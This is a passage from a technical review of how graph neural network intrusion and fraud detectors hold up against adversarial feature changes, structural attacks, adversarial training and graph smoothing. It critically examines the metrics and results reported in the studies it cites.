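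A flow's own features also enter only through the two averages. If an attacker controls $m_v$ of the $n_v$ flows at an endpoint and shifts a feature by $\delta$ in each, the average there moves by

$$\Delta\bar e_v=\frac{m_v}{n_v}\,\delta .$$

When a server endpoint has 100 flows, changing one flow by $\delta$ moves the endpoint's average by only $\delta/100$. A client program usually opens a new port for each connection, so the client's endpoint often has a single flow, and its average moves by the full $\delta$.

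E-GraphSAGE reached an F1 between 0.97 and 1.00 on four datasets of traffic from connected devices, but attacks make up 80 to 99.99 per cent of the flows in those datasets. On one of them, NF-BoT-IoT, a detector that flagged every flow would score 0.99, more than E-GraphSAGE's 0.97. The later robustness tests used more realistic mixtures of attack and normal traffic.

### Preset changes that defeated other models

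In *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection*, Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2021) represented both machines and flows as nodes and linked each flow to its source and destination. They used CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset that mixes ordinary traffic with attacks such as port scans, password guessing and floods of requests. They compared their GNN with four models that classify each flow separately.

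One experiment increased the packet size of malicious flows by up to 200 bytes, and another lengthened the gaps between packets by up to 2 seconds. The GNN's F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed at about 0.99, while the other models' scores fell by up to 50 per cent.

In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) tried larger changes to more features. They compared E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE, which applies GraphSAGE to a line graph, with a random forest. Their data covered five botnets (networks of infected computers) from CTU-13 and eight types of attack from ToN-IoT, with ten benign flows for every malicious one.

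The feature attack raised one or more of the duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and number of packets of every malicious flow, covering all 15 possible combinations. It added the same amount to each chosen feature, in nine steps from 1 to 1,024. An intruder can produce such increases by adding delays, junk data or extra packets.

On CTU-13, the random forest's detection rate dropped to about 0.1 at the largest step. The two GNNs' rates started at 0.93 and 0.92 and fell only slightly at the largest steps. On ToN-IoT, the random forest's rate fell less and the GNNs' rates did not fall at all. However, the same GNNs failed badly when the attacker added connections.

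Neither study trained its GNN on perturbed traffic, so the resistance did not come from adversarial training. More recently, *On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network* (2026) also found a large gap on another dataset, CIC-IDS2018. Its GNN was at most 1.53 per cent more accurate than classic models on normal samples, but 26 to 59 per cent more accurate on adversarial ones.

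The measures in the two earlier studies could hide successful attacks. Venturi and colleagues plot averages over all 15 combinations and all the detectors for a dataset, but an intruder would use the most effective combination. If one combination completely defeated one of the five botnet detectors, the average for CTU-13 would fall by less than 2 per cent. In Pujol-Perich and colleagues' results, if a class with 0.5 per cent of the flows became undetectable, the weighted F1 could fall by only about 0.005.

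### Does the topology explain the resistance?

Pujol-Perich and colleagues argue that many attacks have a pattern of connections that the attacker cannot change. For example, a port scan needs one machine to contact many ports, and a distributed flood needs many machines to send traffic to a single target. Padding the packets does not change either pattern.

This is plausible in principle, but Pujol-Perich and colleagues' model and E-GraphSAGE are poorly suited to detecting such shapes. Both start every machine or endpoint with the same constant and then average over its flows. The average of 10,000 identical messages equals the average of one, so neither model can count connections directly. They can detect the mix of flows at an endpoint, for example whether most resemble scanning. Pujol-Perich and colleagues' model also treats a flow's source and destination differently, so it can detect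 whether a machine mostly sends or mostly receives.

Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) provide some indirect evidence for this reading in *REAL-IoT*. When they removed 30 per cent of the edges from a graph, E-GraphSAGE's F1 stayed at 0.88 to 0.89. The removal should have lowered F1 for a model that relied on the number of connections, but would barely change it for a model that relied on averages if the remaining flows had a similar mixture.

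The untouched evidence may therefore be mostly the features of other flows at the same endpoints. The larger the attacker's share of those flows, the less of this evidence remains. In the Menti botnet's test data, Venturi and colleagues count 204 malicious flows and 201 compromised endpoints. Most of these malicious flows probably shared their source endpoint with few or no other flows, which left little at that end to dilute the change. LineGraphSAGE should dilute a direct change even less, because GraphSAGE applies separate weights to a node's own features. Yet it resisted about as well as E-GraphSAGE, so dilution does not fully explain the results.

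Part of the difference may come from comparing neural networks with decision trees. One fixed increase can change a tree's decision on many malicious flows because its output jumps at its cut-offs. A neural network usually receives scaled features and responds more gradually. If byte counts have a standard deviation of 50,000, adding 1,024 bytes shifts the feature by only 0.02 standard deviations. This cannot explain the whole difference either, because adding 1,024 packets or seconds is a very large change for most flows.

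Neither study includes a good neural network without message passing, which would help separate the two explanations. Pujol-Perich and colleagues did test an ordinary neural network, but it had an F1 of zero on five of the eleven attack types before they changed anything. AdaBoost, another of their comparison models, had an F1 of zero on ten. Their only competent comparison models were a random forest and a single decision tree. Venturi and colleagues used only a random forest. Both studies show that these GNNs withstood changes that made tree models fail, but not that message passing was the reason.

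### What changes when the attack searches for weaknesses

In the early tests, the researchers decided in advance which few features to change and by how much. An optimised attack such as PGD instead uses the GNN's gradients or outputs to choose the changes. Venturi and colleagues tried 135 preset variants on each test set, but even that many cannot show how badly a detector might do in the worst case.

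Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2021) had already reported a counterexample. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Attacks Against Graph-Neural-Network-Based IoT Network Intrusion Detection System*, they trained a surrogate GNN, used it to find the most influential features, and selected vulnerable nodes to attack. On the UNSW-SOSR2019 dataset, small changes to those features reduced precision by more than 30 per cent for two GNNs, a GCN and JK-Net, which combines the outputs of several layers.

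In the worst case Venturi and colleagues report, that attack lowered precision from 0.85 to 0.5. They fairly object that a real intruder may not control the nodes the attack selects. The fall in precision also does not show how many intrusions the attack hid, because extra false alarms lower precision too. Still, the result shows that using a graph does not by itself make a detector robust to feature changes.

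### PGD against three detectors

REAL-IoT applied PGD to E-GraphSAGE and two other detectors: CAGN-GAT Fusion, which uses attention, and Anomal-E, which learns from unlabelled traffic. Zhan and colleagues combined flows from several public datasets and standardised each feature, so the limits on PGD's changes are in standard deviations. Their nodes are IP addresses without ports, so one node can have many more flows than in the original E-GraphSAGE.

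The table gives selected results. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious flow above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | PGD limit | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | none | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
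| CAGN-GAT | none | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| CAGN-GAT | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CAGN-GAT | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| CAGN-GAT | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Anomal-E | none | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Anomal-E | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Anomal-E | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Only CAGN-GAT became clearly worse at catching intrusions. At the largest limit, PGD lowered its recall from 0.74 to 0.54, so the detector missed at least 27 per cent of the malicious flows it had caught before.

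E-GraphSAGE caught more malicious flows under attack, but at the largest limit it also raised many more false alarms. Judging from its precision, recall and accuracy, it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of benign flows before the attack and about 40 per cent afterwards. Its AUC did not fall, so it still ranked flows about as well as before. The scores had shifted past a fixed threshold, much as in the sensor detectors, and resetting the threshold might have undone most of the damage.

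Anomal-E missed 90 per cent of malicious flows before the attack. At a limit of 0.10, it flagged essentially all flows, which doubled its F1 but left it useless as a detector.

The results for E-GraphSAGE are weak evidence of robustness, because this PGD attack seems to have searched poorly. With feature changes limited to 0.3, the detector did slightly better than with no attack, so leaving the features unchanged would have done more harm. PGD can raise the loss by making existing mistakes more confident without causing new ones, and an attack with a better objective might find much more damaging changes within the same limit.

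These tests also do not model a realistic intruder. Zhan and colleagues note that PGD needs access to the model and that changing features can produce invalid traffic. The many false alarms suggest that their attack also altered benign flows, which an intruder usually cannot do. An intruder who only wants to hide also has no reason to cause false alarms. A test that altered only malicious flows and measured recall would be closer to the threat that Pujol-Perich and Venturi had in mind.

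Comparisons between the detectors need some caution too, because the limits differ. At 0.5, the largest limit below 0.7 that two detectors share, E-GraphSAGE had an F1 of 0.87 and CAGN-GAT 0.69. This fits the earlier suspicion that attention can amplify feature changes, but the models differ in other ways. The starting scores are also inconsistent. E-GraphSAGE's accuracy before the attack is 0.90 in this test, but its accuracy on the combined data is 0.675 elsewhere in the paper.

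The black-box attacks in REAL-IoT removed edges or injected nodes, so they do not show how well an attacker without access to the model could do by changing features alone. Injecting nodes equal to 20 per cent of the graph lowered E-GraphSAGE's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.73, the same level as under PGD at its largest limit. PGD damaged CAGN-GAT considerably more than node injection did, leaving an F1 of 0.62 rather than 0.75. These results do not settle which kind of attack is stronger, because the number of injected nodes and the size of a feature change are not directly comparable, but they do weaken the general claim that feature changes are a minor threat to GNNs.

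### Checking whether features fit their neighbours

Zhan and colleagues also tried a defence in which a large language model inspects the graph before the GNN does. They prompt the model to compare a node's bytes, packets, duration, protocol and other raw features with those of its neighbours, and to score the node from 0 (consistent) to 1 (highly anomalous). They then remove the flagged nodes and their edges.

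They tested this only against injected nodes. In a graph with 1,000 original and 200 injected nodes, GPT-4o correctly flagged 197 nodes and wrongly flagged 58. LLaMA 4 Maverick correctly flagged all 200 and wrongly flagged 69, while Claude 3.5 Haiku found none and wrongly flagged 164. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

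CAGN-GAT had an F1 of 0.838 after GPT-4o's filtering, compared with a baseline of 0.821. In a short companion paper, *Poster* (2025), Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi label that baseline as the clean graph. They give no score for the attacked graph without filtering, so readers cannot calculate how much of the damage the filter repaired.

The test may also have been too easy. According to the method description in *REAL-IoT*, Zhan and colleagues gave the language model summaries that separated original flows from those connected to "synthetic attack infrastructure", a label that a real operator would not have. The prompt in their appendix does not mention this separation, so it is unclear how much the models relied on it.

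It is an open question whether the check would help against changed features. It might catch crude padding that makes a flow stand out. But if an intruder makes malicious traffic resemble the benign traffic around it, that traffic also fits its neighbours better, and the check would give it a lower anomaly score.

Cost was another obstacle, since GPT-4o charged about 5 cents per call. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, recorded 600,000 nodes in one day on one company's network, so checking each node once would have cost about 30,000 dollars a day at that price.

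### Choosing features and endpoints together

*GIANT* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of attack. It injects extra flows and leaves existing traffic unchanged. The attack represents the traffic as a hypothetical line graph, then chooses the new flows' endpoints and optimises their features. Zhao and colleagues report that it is effective and transfers between detectors on two public datasets, one from connected devices and one from a cloud environment.

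GIANT adds flows, so its success does not show how well an attacker could do by only changing the features of existing flows. A malicious flow still has to carry out the intrusion, which limits how far its features can change. The attacker can choose an added flow's features almost entirely for their effect on the detector, because that flow does not have to carry out the intrusion. If an endpoint has one malicious flow, adding one benign-looking flow moves the endpoint's average features halfway towards those of the new flow, without changing the malicious one.

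### When the graph protects

The graph should protect the detector best when the attacker controls a small share of the flows at both endpoints and the remaining flows still carry evidence of the intrusion. If the remaining flows are all ordinary traffic, averaging dilutes the evidence of the intrusion as much as it dilutes the attacker's feature changes.

Protection is much weaker when the attacker controls most of the flows at an endpoint, when a new port gives each flow its own node, or when the model processes a flow's own features separately. It disappears if the attacker can change the neighbouring evidence, as in the indirect attacks on sensors, or add to it, as GIANT does. Even under good conditions, robustness on one network may not carry over to another. When Wang and colleagues retested five graph-based intrusion detectors, they struggled to reproduce published false-alarm and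 robustness results, and the detectors performed considerably worse on a new dataset from a company's network.

A detector that averages the features of a machine's flows can handle port scans poorly, even though they are the standard example of an attack with a recognisable shape. If 900 of a machine's 1,000 flows belong to the scan, changing them all by one standard deviation moves the machine's average by 0.9 standard deviations. A detector that also used the number of ports contacted would have evidence that padding cannot remove. The intruder could reduce that number only by scanning less or by spreading the scan over more machines or a longer time.

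## Adversarial training

The GNNs that withstood padded packets and longer pauses had trained only on ordinary traffic. Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs with their correct labels, so that the detector learns to recognise disguised intrusions. This is the most direct defence against feature changes, and it probably helps against changes like those used in training. But few studies have tested it on GNN detectors under feature attacks, and the most striking result, an attack success rate of 1.45 per cent, is weaker evidence than it appears.

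### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss on the training graph small. Adversarial training makes the loss small after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\Delta\in B}\ \sum_{v\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\Delta,\,A)_v,\;y_v\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the threat model, summed over the labelled nodes $V_L$. $B$ is the set of permitted feature changes. If the detector classifies edges, such as network flows, $\Delta$ changes the edge features and the sum runs over the labelled edges.

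Solving the inner problem exactly is rarely practical, so developers approximate it with PGD. One epoch of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting change for every feature, between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Run PGD for $T$ steps with the weights fixed, and after each step correct any values that break the rules of the data.
3. Compute the loss on the final altered graph with the correct labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

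The next epoch starts with a new perturbation, because the old one fitted the old weights.

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the GNN, so an epoch takes $T+1$ forward-backward passes instead of one. In *Adversarial Hierarchical-Aware Edge Attention Learning Method for Network Intrusion Detection*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest 10 to 20 steps and train for 2,000 epochs, which means 22,000 to 42,000 passes instead of 2,000. They give the attack's computation as proportional to $T$ times the number of edges times the number of features per edge, which is an underestimate because every gradient also has to pass through the hidden layers.

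Some methods require less computation. SepAT replaces the inner loop with a formula for the worst direction. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* starts with a money-laundering detector that has finished ordinary training, then trains it on attacked graphs for at most 20 more epochs.

### How graphs differ from images

Adversarial training became a standard defence for image classifiers, where each image has its own perturbation, so the inner problem splits into one small problem per image. Cao, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) that message passing prevents this split. A change to one node's features also changes what its neighbours receive, so the attack has to treat the whole feature matrix at once.

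Training against one perturbation shared by all targets can make the training attack weaker than a real one. Suppose an honest and a fraudulent account share a neighbour, and raising the neighbour's feature raises both scores. The attack tries to raise the honest account's score and lower the fraudulent one's, but PGD can give the neighbour only one value, so the two gradients partly cancel. A fraudster with one account to hide has no such conflict. Training against a separate perturbation for each target would avoid the problem but require much more computation.

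Anomalies are also rare. If 1 per cent of accounts are fraudulent, 99 of every 100 terms in the sum belong to honest accounts. Unless the loss gives fraud more weight, PGD may raise it mostly by causing false alarms, which leaves the detector with little training on disguised fraud. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks* addresses this by letting the attacker change only illicit payments and raise the loss only on those. It also gives illicit payments seven times the weight of others when updating the detector.

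An image remains valid after a small change to almost any pixel, but many small changes to a flow record produce one that could not occur in real traffic. Yan and colleagues include a "protocol projection" after each PGD step to keep flows valid, but do not specify its rules. These rules are important because the method replaces each category, such as the protocol, with a number calculated from the training labels. Only a few of these numbers correspond to a real protocol, and a small PGD step usually ends between them. A detector trained on impossible records may use part of its capacity to detect attacks that nobody can carry out.

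Another problem, robust overfitting, also affects image classifiers. The trained model resists attacks on its training data but not on new data. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected gap between the two losses for a GCN with $K$ layers, which is of the order of

$$(\eta K C)^{M}\Big(\alpha_x\,\epsilon+\frac{KC}{n}\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest learning rate, $M$ is the number of weight updates and $n$ is the number of labelled nodes. $\alpha_x$ measures how quickly the loss gradient changes with the features. $C$ depends on the weights, the features and the graph, and grows quickly with the number of layers. Labelling more nodes shrinks only the second term. The first term grows with the budget, which suggests that a detector trained against larger changes may need other protection against overfitting, such as limits on its weights. However, with thousands of updates,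 the formula is much too loose to predict the size of the gap.

### AH-EAT and the 1.45 per cent

Yan and colleagues' detector, AH-EAT, represents IP addresses as nodes and flows as edges. It uses attention to weight the flows at each address, separates malicious from benign flows, and then identifies the type of attack. During training, PGD alters the flow features but not the connections.

The robustness test compared AH-EAT with three detectors that had no adversarial training. E-GCN is a version of E-GraphSAGE that uses a GCN's aggregation rule.

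| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Reported attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | E-GraphSAGE | 98.48 | 81.66 | 18.34 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | E-GCN | 98.91 | 53.50 | 46.50 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | Anomal-E | 97.83 | 11.97 | 88.03 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | AH-EAT | 98.55 | 98.55 | 1.45 |
| ToN-IoT | E-GraphSAGE | 82.37 | 19.58 | 80.42 |
| ToN-IoT | E-GCN | 80.67 | 30.64 | 69.36 |
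| ToN-IoT | AH-EAT | 84.38 | 84.38 | 15.62 |

Attack success rates against undefended detectors on CIC-IDS2018 therefore range from 18 to 88 per cent. But Yan and colleagues count every misclassified flow as a success for the attacker, including those the detector already got wrong. AH-EAT's 1.45 per cent is its ordinary error rate, since its accuracy was 98.55 per cent with and without the attack. The attack lowered E-GraphSAGE's accuracy by about 17 points.

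The measure also combines missed intrusions with false alarms. Malicious flows make up about 12 per cent of CIC-IDS2018, so Anomal-E's accuracy of 11.97 per cent matches what it would score by flagging every flow. It also failed by flagging everything under PGD in REAL-IoT. The attack probably made the detector useless by causing false alarms, without hiding any intrusions.

Yan and colleagues do not report which attack they used in the test, its budget or its number of steps, so it is unclear whether it matched the PGD attack used in training. If it did, the result shows protection only against the attack used in training. Accuracy also did not change by even 0.01 points on either dataset, which is odd because a large test set normally contains some flows close to the threshold. Training may have caused this by flattening the loss around each flow, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient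 even if damaging changes exist. Testing with an attack that uses only the detector's outputs could check this.

In a separate comparison of detection accuracy, AH-EAT scored only 88.03 per cent on CIC-IDS2018, with an F1 of 82.43 per cent. A detector that never raised an alarm would get the same two scores if F1 is averaged over both classes, weighted by class size. It would also be perfectly robust, since no feature change could alter its decisions. Yan and colleagues do not explain why the same model scores 98.55 per cent in the robustness test. In their abstract, they report an average accuracy of 90.73 per cent for AH-EAT over four datasets and describe it as better than earlier methods, but E-GraphSAGE averages 93.17 per cent in the same comparison.

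The other detectors differ from AH-EAT in architecture, so the most informative test compares AH-EAT with and without adversarial training. Yan and colleagues ran this test on two other datasets. On UNSW-NB15, the version without adversarial training was only 11.97 per cent accurate before any attack, so its failure under attack is not evidence about robustness. BoT-IoT provides reasonable evidence that the training helped, because the attack lowered accuracy from 78.90 to 72.81 per cent without it but only from 81.46 to 81.15 per cent with it. However, the task there was to name the type of attack, and 99.99 per cent of BoT-IoT flows are malicious. Almost all the errors must have confused one attack with another or raised a false alarm about one of the few benign flows. Hardly any can have let an intrusion pass as benign, but only because benign flows are rare in training.

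### Robustness by memory

Even a correct test can make adversarial training look better than it is. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) identified such a flaw in earlier work on citation networks. These networks are usually studied in a transductive setting, where the training graph already contains the test nodes with their features and connections, but without their labels. Only the attacker's changes are new at test time.

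Gosch and colleagues prove that perfect robustness is trivial to achieve in this set-up. A defender can store the clean graph and run any GNN on that copy instead of the attacked graph, so accuracy under attack equals accuracy without an attack. This works against both feature and edge changes because the stored copy keeps the original features and edges. It would be useless in practice because the detector would also ignore every new account and payment.

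Real models can use a similar shortcut. Earlier defences combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes on the clean graph and a second model trains on those predictions. Because the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, the second model learns the first model's pre-attack predictions for them. When Gosch and colleagues tested the two methods separately on Cora, self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

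GPRGNN learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. After it was trained against a very strong edge attack, its accuracy barely changed however many edges were altered. The model had learned to ignore the edges and had memorized the guessed label that went with each node's features. This shortcut would probably fail against a feature attack, which changes the features the model uses to retrieve the label.

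Inductive evaluation prevents the model from memorising clean test nodes by keeping them out of the training graph and adding them only for the test. Adversarial training still worked against edge changes in this harder setting. On the citation network Citeseer, changing 25 per cent of the edges reduced a GCN's accuracy from 72.0 to 45.3 per cent, while an adversarially trained GPRGNN fell only from 73.7 to 70.1 per cent. GPRGNN without adversarial training fell to about 51 per cent, so most of the difference came from the training rather than the architecture.

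AH-EAT avoids the simplest form of this flaw because Yan and colleagues built separate graphs from 70 and 30 per cent of the flows. But if they assigned flows at random, near-identical flows from the same attack could appear in both graphs. Splitting by time, as *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks* does with its money-laundering data, better matches real use, where a detector trained on past activity must classify new activity.

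### Defences against poisoned training data

Two defences for fraud detectors address feature changes but mainly target poisoning. *Improving Robustness of GNN-based Anomaly Detection by Graph Adversarial Training* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2024) trains a generator that changes both features and edges. The generator's objective has one term for making the detector misclassify nodes and another for making it mispredict which nodes are connected. The paper's defence, PB-AAD, trains on the generator's output. It pulls each node's representation towards those of its neighbours and away from the perturbed versions, and also tries to recover a clean graph.

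The table compares PB-AAD with GIN, the architecture it builds on, and with GeniePath, the strongest undefended detector under most of these attacks. The scores are AUC before and after the generator's attack.

| Dataset | GIN | GeniePath | PB-AAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 0.729 → 0.612 | 0.739 → 0.654 | 0.741 → 0.691 |
| Reddit users | 0.703 → 0.591 | 0.725 → 0.619 | 0.731 → 0.635 |
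| Bitcoin traders (Alpha) | 0.847 → 0.638 | 0.849 → 0.698 | 0.851 → 0.721 |
| Amazon reviewers | 0.793 → 0.615 | 0.838 → 0.653 | 0.851 → 0.701 |

PB-AAD outperformed both on every dataset, but it still lost much of its ability to rank fraud above honest activity. On the Bitcoin data, tripling the attacker's budget reduced its AUC to 0.586, only 0.015 above GeniePath's and not far above chance.

These results do not show how well PB-AAD resists feature evasion. Zheng and colleagues tested the two parts of the generator's objective separately, but both versions could change edges as well as features, so neither test restricted the attack to the features of an already trained detector.

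In *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, also from 2024, Wu, Liu and colleagues used preset changes instead of an optimised attack. In their medical insurance data, they chose features that a fraudster might control, such as the amount reimbursed, and set them to values from the middle of the normal range in some fraudulent claims. They also connected these claims to honest ones. Their defence, GLSGNN, learns a corrected version of the graph along with the detector's weights, but does not train on attacks that adapt to the model.

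When Wu and colleagues disguised 25 per cent of the fraud, GLSGNN's AUC hardly changed, going from 0.967 to 0.965 on the Amazon data and from 0.730 to 0.733 on the insurance data. But the attack was weak. It lowered an ordinary GCN's AUC only from 0.830 to 0.824 on the Amazon data and an ordinary GAT's only from 0.688 to 0.686 on the insurance data. GLSGNN was clearly the more accurate detector on the insurance data, but these tests could hardly show whether it was more robust.

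The poisoning attack that Wu and colleagues tested is probably not harder to defend against than evasion, though they chose poisoning because they consider it harder. The disguised claims apparently kept their fraud labels, so every model, defended or not, could learn to recognize disguised fraud from them. This resembles adversarial training with preset perturbations. In an evasion attack, the disguise first appears after training, so a model without adversarial training has seen no examples of it.

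### Training against changed connections

Two recent studies apply adversarial training to changes in the graph's structure. To harden E-GraphSAGE, Galli and colleagues first trained it on ordinary traffic for 100 epochs. They then trained it for another 100 epochs, adding copies of benign flows with new endpoints chosen from the nodes with the fewest connections. They increased the number of copies every 20 epochs and left the flow features unchanged. This method needs no gradients, so it avoids the computationally intensive inner loop, but its examples are not the worst case for the current model.

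Adversarial training greatly improved detection of some attacks. It raised the average detection rate for the Menti botnet from 0.027 to 0.926 when compromised machines opened extra benign connections. Galli and colleagues did not test feature changes, and they note that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble the training examples.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks* studies an attack that changes the recipients of payments but keeps amounts and times fixed. In a synthetic test with eleven patterns, such as cycles of payments, rerouting 10 per cent of payments lowered the average AUPRC of an undefended model from 99 to 80 per cent, while adversarially trained models still scored about 88 per cent. Rerouting only 0.5 per cent of payments during training gave most of this benefit.

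The study's money-laundering test uses a more realistic attacker, who can reroute only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts. Rerouting half of these payments lowered the undefended model's AUPRC by up to a fifth. With adversarial training, the optimised attack did about as little damage as random rerouting had done to the undefended model.

Neither study tested whether this protection extends to feature changes, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks* warns that it may not. Structural training might even make feature attacks easier. Gosch and colleagues found that GPRGNN almost ignored the graph after training against edge changes with no limit per node. In the earlier example of a node averaged with three neighbours, a feature change at the node has a quarter of its full effect. If the model learns to ignore the neighbours, the effect is four times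 as large. GPRGNN continued to use the graph when the training attack was limited to half of each node's connections. Anyone who trains a detector against structural attacks should therefore measure its resistance to feature changes before and after that training.

### Autoencoders and detectors without labels

Adversarial training can also improve ordinary performance. In *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2021) used PGD to change node features and the weights of existing edges while training graph autoencoders, and penalized any resulting shift in the nodes' representations.

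Huang and colleagues reported better results without an attack in anomaly detection on three networks, and in predicting missing links and grouping similar nodes. In link prediction, AUC rose from 90.6 to 93.0 per cent on Cora and from 88.0 to 92.5 per cent on Citeseer. A likely reason is that real graphs are noisy, so a model that ignores small changes also ignores some of the noise. They wanted to improve representations rather than protect against attackers, so their gains are not evidence of robustness.

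This kind of training has a weakness against evasion that supervised training does not. Its inner attack raises the reconstruction error, which causes false alarms on normal data. An evader wants to lower the error of an anomaly, but unlabelled training data contain no known anomalies on which to simulate this. The penalty could even help the evader, because it teaches the model to represent similar nodes similarly, and a well-disguised anomaly is similar to a normal node. The same concern applies to forecasting detectors such as GDN, which adversarial training might protect from false alarms while leaving hidden attacks undetected.

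### False alarms, accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

To catch disguised fraud, a detector has to flag accounts that look slightly more honest than fraud usually does, and some of those accounts are honest. Suppose a detector flags accounts with a feature above 0.6, which catches all 1,000 fraudulent accounts among 100,000 and raises no false alarms. If fraudsters can lower the feature by 0.1, the threshold has to drop to 0.5. If 1 per cent of the honest accounts lie between 0.5 and 0.6, this produces 990 false alarms, almost one for every real case.

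Galli and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. Hardening raised the average F1 on CTU-13 slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962, but average precision fell from 0.980 to 0.974. For the Virut botnet, the figures imply that the hardened detector caught about 200 more malicious flows but raised false alarms from about 130 to 340. An operator might accept that trade, but it isn't visible in Virut's F1 score, which was the same before and after hardening.

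How well adversarial training protects against other attacks depends on how much they differ from the training attack. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against two edge attacks, one that limits changes per node and one that doesn't. On Citeseer, models tested against the attack they weren't trained on were only 1.6 to 3.4 points less accurate than models trained on it. Both attacks change edges, so this is weak evidence of how well the protection would extend to feature attacks. The effect also depends on the architecture, since adversarial training on Ethereum data reduced the robustness of detectors that sample neighbours. A fair test of a defended model needs an adaptive attack, preferably one that differs from the training attack.

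Training against an unrealistically strong attacker can be worse than no defence. In the money-laundering tests, training against criminals who reroute their own payments changed AUPRC on unattacked data by at most 1.3 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. Training against an attacker who can reroute anyone's payments lowered it by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the resulting model did worse than the undefended one even under attacks that rerouted up to 2 per cent of all payments.

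## Graph smoothing and graph cleaning

Graph smoothing and graph cleaning are defences that change a detector's input, whereas adversarial training changes its weights. Smoothing pulls the features of connected nodes towards each other to try to average out small adversarial changes. Cleaning removes edges that look adversarial. Smoothing works well against random noise, and cleaning works well against some structural attacks, but there is little evidence that either defends against feature evasion. In anomaly detection, smoothing may even make evasion easier.

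### Laplacian smoothing

Laplacian smoothing replaces the feature matrix $X$ with the matrix $F$ that minimises

$$\lVert F-X\rVert_F^2+\lambda\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\lVert f_u-f_v\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term keeps the new features close to the given ones. The second adds up the squared differences across all edges, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution

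$$F=(I+\lambda L)^{-1}X,\qquad L=D-A,$$

where $D$ has each node's number of connections on its diagonal. The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian.

This operation is a low-pass filter. Any feature is a weighted sum of the eigenvectors of $L$, which are patterns over the graph, and each pattern's eigenvalue $\mu_k$ measures how much it varies across edges. A constant pattern on a connected graph has $\mu=0$, while a pattern that changes sharply between neighbours has a high $\mu$, or a high frequency. Smoothing multiplies each pattern by $1/(1+\lambda\mu_k)$, so it leaves the constant pattern unchanged and shrinks the others, the highest-frequency ones most.

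Message passing does something similar. One gradient step from $X$ with step size $1/(2\lambda)$ gives $(I-L)X$, and with the normalised Laplacian $I-\hat A$ this is $\hat AX$, the aggregation step of a GCN. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks*, also expand the full solution into a series of such steps:

$$F\approx\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\sum_{s=0}^{S}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^s\hat A^sX .$$

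With $\lambda=1$, the original features get a weight of 1/2, the features after one round of averaging get 1/4, those after two rounds get 1/8, and so on. A GNN therefore already smooths its input to some extent, and a smoothing defence smooths it further.

### Random noise and chosen noise

If each node's feature has an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, an average with weights $a_u$ has an error with variance $\sigma^2\sum_u a_u^2$. Averaging equally over 100 nodes cuts the typical error to a tenth, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel.

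Liu, Ying and colleagues prove a version of this for training. They show that the gap in loss between a smoothing model trained on noisy features and the best possible model for clean ones is at most of the order of $\tau\log n/n$, plus a term that vanishes as training continues. $n$ is the number of nodes, and $\tau$ ranges from 1, when the averages spread their weight evenly over the graph, to $n$, when every node is isolated. They assume that $\tau/n$ goes to zero as the graph grows, which cannot happen at a fixed $\lambda$ because each node keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its own noise. At the $\lambda$ of 64 used in their illustrations, however, that minimum is under 2 per cent.

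In their experiments on Coauthor-CS, a graph of computer scientists linked by joint papers, an ordinary neural network reached 22.3 per cent accuracy under heavy Gaussian noise, a GCN reached 61.3 per cent, and a model that uses the series above reached 87.1 per cent. But on Wisconsin, a small web graph in which linked pages tend to belong to different classes, the ordinary network beat the GCN by 78.6 to 48.0 per cent when there was hardly any noise, because averaging over neighbours of another class did more harm than the noise.

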